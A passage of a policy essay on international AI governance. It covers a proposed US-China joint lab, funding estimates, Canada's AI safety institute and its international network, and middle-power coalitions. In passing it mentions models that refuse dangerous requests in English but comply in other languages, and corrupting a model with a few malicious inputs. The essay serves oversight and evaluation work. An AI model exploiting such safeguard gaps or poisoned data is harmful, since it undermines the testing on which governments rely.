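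The lab would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and the two governments would channel their AI investment into it. From one base model, it would produce an American and a Chinese version, each adapted to that country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Otherwise, both might have the same model, but one might have only enough chips to run a ten-thousandth as many copies as the other.

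*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers only a partial answer to the credibility problem. Countries could raise their contributions step by step, each matching the other, and the more a country spends on the joint lab, the less likely it is to be hiding another lab of similar size. But a state that already has the joint model may not need a lab that large, because it could improve the model in secret with a much smaller team.

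Goldstein and Salib's plan also distributes power differently from the scenarios footnote. Each government would end up with its own version of the most powerful AI and its own army. That would preserve the balance between the two countries, but it would leave Americans and Chinese dependent on the domestic checks that Cass-Beggs and da Mota think might fail. A lab meant to prevent tyranny would have to keep the system under joint control after training it, and the two governments would find that much harder to accept than getting a copy each.

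### What it might cost

Some proposals for an international AI organisation have total budgets above $100 billion. To get a sense of realistic costs, Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, reviewed 20 existing bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, has a budget of $10 million a year, while member states spend $3 billion a year on the International Space Station. Curl's estimates for an AI organisation vary even more widely, depending on what it would do:

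| Function | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

A joint lab belongs in the research row, so it would cost between a third of the space station's budget and a little over three times as much. Even the upper figure may not be enough to compete at the frontier. Curl noted in 2024 that large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and doubted that an international organisation could match them.

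Smaller sums can still pay for good research. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute outside the big companies, spent only $30 million a year on computing. Curl says a lab that studied only AI risks would need enough computing power to test and adjust existing models, but not to train new ones. A group of willing states could probably afford such a lab. OpenSeek, or a lab with the exclusive right to build the riskiest systems, would need the hardware that companies now own, or more government spending than any of the organisations Curl reviewed received.

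Who funds the lab affects what it is willing to do. The World Health Organization gets over 75 percent of its budget from voluntary contributions, and some observers thought it was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. Curl wants an AI organisation to be able to do its core work even if all voluntary funding stopped. Compulsory fees could depend on how many researchers each country supplies. At CERN, this would make Italy, with 16.1 percent of the personnel, pay more than Germany, with 9.3 percent, despite Germany's larger economy. Curl would cap the fees and require hiring on merit so that members could not manipulate the formula.

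*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, lists as an advantage that members could withhold investment to show concern about safety or security. Funding for the lab's core work cannot be both compulsory and open to withholding. Compulsory fees seem better, provided members have a separate right to stop dangerous projects, because under voluntary funding the richest member could threaten to withhold its contribution to get its way on everything else.

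### Why a leading power might refuse

A CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and there is no agreement on how to govern it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's answer is to divide military power as described above. This is a serious response to the fear that one country will seize the lab, but it does little to address the fear that the lab's members will dominate everyone else. One participant in the 2025 workshop observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI.

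A joint lab might also speed up AI development. Goldstein and Salib expect the lab to be more careful about safety, since neither country would fear falling behind the other. But their plan requires the lab to stay ahead of every competitor, including companies left out of the merger, so it could not pause for long. The 2024 treaty plan avoids this problem by forbidding anyone else to build the systems reserved for the joint lab, but it requires inspectors who can find a secret project.

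The country leading the AI race would give up the most by entering a joint lab. Goldstein and Salib reply that it would only be "giving up a shot at ruling the world", and that both countries would escape the risk of annihilation. This argument should appeal to a government that thinks the race is close, but it will be much less persuasive to one that expects to win easily and does not believe its rival would dare attack.

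Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design meant to be easier for the United States to join. The research note includes a draft treaty in plain English and models its plan on Intelsat, the international project that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would lead the AGI project and share the benefits broadly with non-members. Forethought considers this design unusually feasible for an international AGI project and much safer than a purely American one. The tradeoff is a weaker check on the United States. If China shared in the benefits but not in control, it could do little to stop an American faction from taking over the project.

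Governments have so far asked for something more modest than a joint lab. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could examine companies' models without building its own.

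## Safety institutes and what Canada can do

National AI safety institutes already examine companies' models without building their own, though mostly with the companies' permission. Canada launched one on 12 November 2024. A month later, da Mota and Cass-Beggs published a short article on what the institute should do with its C$50 million.

The money covers five years, so the institute has about C$10 million a year. Cass-Beggs (2024), in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, noted that the same federal budget gave C$2 billion to computing capacity, forty times the institute's total funding. The institute belongs to the federal innovation department and has two research streams. In one, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds academics, many of them at the national AI institutes Amii, Mila and Vector. In the other, the National Research Council runs government-directed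 projects on cybersecurity and international AI safety, some of which da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected to be classified. Canada was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

### Three requests

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs wanted the institute to focus on the most severe risks that countries can address only together, such as loss of control and the misuse of advanced systems. This would protect Canadians and give Canada a central place in the international talks.

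They also wanted some of the money to go to law, the social sciences and the humanities. Testing a model cannot settle who should permit a dangerous system, how much risk a society should accept, or how governments should act together in an emergency. In April 2024, Cass-Beggs had also asked for a central body within government to turn the institute's research into policy. The December article does not include that proposal, which is a pity, because without such a body nobody in Ottawa has the job of acting on the institute's findings.

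Finally, they asked Canada to specialise in safety. The next generation of general-purpose models may cost tens of billions of dollars, so Canada will probably not produce the next OpenAI. But developers may fail to make those models reliable enough for wide use, and smaller systems that are safe by design could then be worth more.

That is a commercial bet, and Canada loses it if customers prefer the most capable model despite its faults. The case for working on evaluations and verification is stronger, because any serious agreement would need both, no matter who sells the models.

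### What the institute has done since

CIFAR had C$27 million, and its first grants were small, with up to C$100,000 for one-year projects and up to C$700,000 for longer ones (Hemmadi, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*, 2025). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists ten small projects on misinformation, trustworthy models and real-world safety, and two larger ones on AI-generated content in the justice system and bias against dialects. The National Research Council has started 13 projects, on subjects including deepfakes, robots, autonomous agents and benchmarks.

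Most of this is useful, but da Mota and Cass-Beggs asked for something else first. Canada can do much about fake evidence in its own courts without outside help. The agent projects are closer to what they asked for, and so is a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The partnership is worth C$1 million, two percent of the Canadian institute's original budget.

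Governance research has had a modest start. Catherine Régis, a law professor, co-directs the CIFAR programme, which planned to fund work on how developers, users and regulators could share information about vulnerabilities. No project on the department's list addresses who should authorise dangerous systems or how much risk is acceptable.

The evidence on the third request is mixed. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes C$50 million in the national strategy of June 2026 as an expansion of the institute, but Counsel Public Affairs traces the sum to the 2024 budget, so it is apparently not new money. The larger investment in safety went to a non-profit led by the Montreal AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as Soltys (2026) describes in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That investment is much closer to the speciality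 that da Mota and Cass-Beggs had in mind.

The Canadian institute has kept its name, but in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and the UK as coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions public trust, adoption and new jobs, but not catastrophic risks. Members can still test for dangerous capabilities, but the new name makes such tests easier to neglect.

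Canada's bilateral work has since moved closer to the first request. Its institute signed a memorandum with its Korean counterpart in July 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). In October, Canada and the UK renewed their partnership with more emphasis on frontier AI. They promised regular exchanges on capabilities and emerging risks, with sensitive reports shared through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The two countries' institutes will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

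### What a network can do without a treaty

The members can test models together. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual exercise led by Singapore and the UK. Joint testing is valuable because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and few institutes have staff who speak all the languages tested.

They can also agree on how to test. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. Suppose one institute gives a model an hour and a web browser for a task, while another gives the same model five minutes and no tools. Their scores will differ, so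 neither government can rely on the other's result. The Canadian institute added a paper on what evaluators should publish. It recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding sensitive test data, such as material on biological weapons, and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

The network cannot authorise a model, forbid one or punish a developer. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" that help governments understand risks and suggest solutions. Institutes often depend on a model's owner even for access to it. When the Canadian institute opened, The Logic reported that Ottawa had not decided whether to seek tests of models before their release. In April 2026 the UK institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic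 had released only to selected organisations. Most other governments had no access to the model, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

If the Canadian institute did get access to an American model and found that it could help a novice make a pathogen, it could warn the developer, the other institutes and the Canadian cabinet. Canada might then restrict the model at home, but only the US government could order the developer to stop work on it. If the developer were Chinese, its government would not be part of the network.

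### Many bodies or one?

Some scholars see the lack of a central authority as an advantage. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue against concentrating AI governance in a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both proposed one. Kerry and colleagues think AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for any single organisation to understand it, and that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow a central body down. With many overlapping bodies, governments can try several approaches at once, and a failure in one place does not stop the rest. Technical organisations agree on internet standards in a similar way, without a central regulator.

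Kerry and colleagues' main example is the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. A group of 49 governments outside the G7 came to support it, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they apply the code. A treaty could hardly have moved as fast. But the code is voluntary, and Kerry and colleagues concede that limits on military AI require agreement between the United States and China. They also admit that engineers had to add security to the internet after building it, which is a worrying precedent if the first serious AI failure could be irreversible.

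Duplication helps find dangers, because ten institutes are more likely than one to notice a flaw. The Brookings argument is therefore persuasive for research and technical standards. It is much less persuasive for a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence, because if nine countries refuse to allow a dangerous training run and a tenth allows it, the run still goes ahead.

Da Mota's co-authored texts treat networks and treaties as complements, although they do not directly discuss choosing between them. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs want the institute to study international questions that a treaty would have to address, and they cite scientists' calls for an international body. In the scenarios report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to prepare for international agreements alongside their national work on AI. A treaty could use tests supplied by the institutes and give the results legal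 force. Institutes and treaties could still compete for political attention, since a government that wants to avoid binding rules can point to its institute as proof that it is already acting.

### Agreements the leading powers could join later

If the leading AI powers are unwilling to cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to prepare agreements those powers could join later. A coalition could draft the text, test inspections on its own data centres and agree on how to report incidents. That would save time if a disaster changed minds in Washington or Beijing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly warns that rapid progress may be politically possible only in a crisis.

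Canada has begun to take similar steps. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for action on AI's risks, which President Trump vehemently opposed, according to Karadeglija's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a call by national leaders that month for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the measures the leaders wanted as binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they included shared incident reporting.

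Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also discussed a "technology stability board" with the G7. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that the board would evaluate models before release, and that Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, including the United States and China, but its recommendations are not legally binding. Governments could set up a similar board for AI without waiting for a treaty, but they could also ignore its advice.

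The Paris Call of November 2026 is closest to the scenarios report's advice. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026), the declaration remains open to new signatories, but the United States, China, Google and Meta have not joined, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

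This route lets middle powers get promises from American companies even when the American government refuses to sign, an advantage the scenarios report does not discuss. The promises may be hard to enforce when keeping them goes against a company's interests, because none of the six governments has jurisdiction over OpenAI's headquarters and a company that stops cooperating may lose little beyond goodwill.

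Middle powers have some leverage as customers. Chatham House expects that they won't break American and Chinese dominance, and that siding with one superpower won't reliably protect them, because an ally may still lack the newest models in a crisis. If they bargain as a bloc, they can appeal to AI companies' need for stable systems and clients who trust them. Chatham House acknowledges that the network of safety institutes is "not designed for political action" but would use it to share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. It also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or the UK host emergency back channels.

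A bloc of customers could plausibly win better access, earlier warnings and more testing. It would have far less influence over a decision to build superintelligence, because a developer that expects to dominate the world economy will not give up the project to keep its Canadian and Norwegian contracts.

The coalition must also decide how to treat the United States, which belongs to the institutes' network. Nichols (2026), in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, reports that experts and policy makers privately doubt American good faith on AI safety, and that some think Canada could lead a coalition. But Washington may never accept rules written on the assumption that it is acting in bad faith. Chatham House, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control,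 and that this requires the support of both the United States and China. An agreement they are meant to join later should leave them some room to renegotiate thresholds and voting rights, even if that annoys the countries that signed first.

### Da Mota on knowledge and sovereignty

In August 2026 the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, asked four experts what security benefits and risks Ottawa should consider after publishing its AI strategy. Da Mota replied that the strategy "mistakes ownership for control". For example, a ministry could run a foreign model on Canadian chips and still depend on it if its staff no longer had the records or skill to check the model's answers. Da Mota calls the missing capacity epistemic sovereignty. It requires Canada to set terms for AI and to keep people who can verify what its institutions know.

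Da Mota thinks an adversary that can make Canadians distrust what they know need not defeat Canada on a battlefield. Deepfakes are cheap to make, and an attacker can corrupt a widely used model with surprisingly few malicious inputs. Military AI could also weaken officers' judgment and make it less clear who is responsible for decisions. Da Mota wants Ottawa to invest in secure public data repositories that record where information came from, and to set terms for the AI that public institutions buy. These measures make sense against deception and dependence. They would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from losing control of a superintelligence, and da Mota does not present them as a way to do so.

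Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, answering in the same forum, also found the strategy too narrow, but for a different reason. Devlen stresses risks that may be irreversible: loss of control, extreme concentration of power and war between great powers, with catastrophic misuse as a possible fourth. All except loss of control could happen before AI surpasses human intelligence. Devlen cites the CIGI scenario exercise and wants Canada to set a mandate and a budget for dealing with these risks. Some object that Canada will not build AGI, but Devlen replies that this is why it should help shape the rules while it can. Devlen's response is closer to the scenarios report than da Mota's own, which mentions neither the exercise nor any treaty.

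Da Mota's other recent work is also mostly about Canada. At a 2026 workshop reported by Ivey Business School, da Mota defined sovereignty as the ability to govern digital infrastructure and apply law to it, and said that Canada has no meaningful ability to do so. For *This think tank rated the Liberal AI strategy poorly for sovereignty* (2026), The Wire Report interviewed da Mota about the Canadian Shield Institute's rating. The 2026 publications listed by Queen's University cover AI in public services, dual-use industry, the Arctic and AI adoption in the armed forces. Only the scenarios report is about international AI governance, and it grew out of a workshop held while da Mota was still at CIGI.

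Da Mota's new job is enough to explain the new subjects, and a few paragraphs on Canadian policy are weak evidence of a changed position on treaties. In the August answer, da Mota even repeats the dilemma from the scenarios report's Precarious Precipice, warning that Canada will weaken its own judgment if it relies on AI too much and lose strategic ground if it relies on AI too little.
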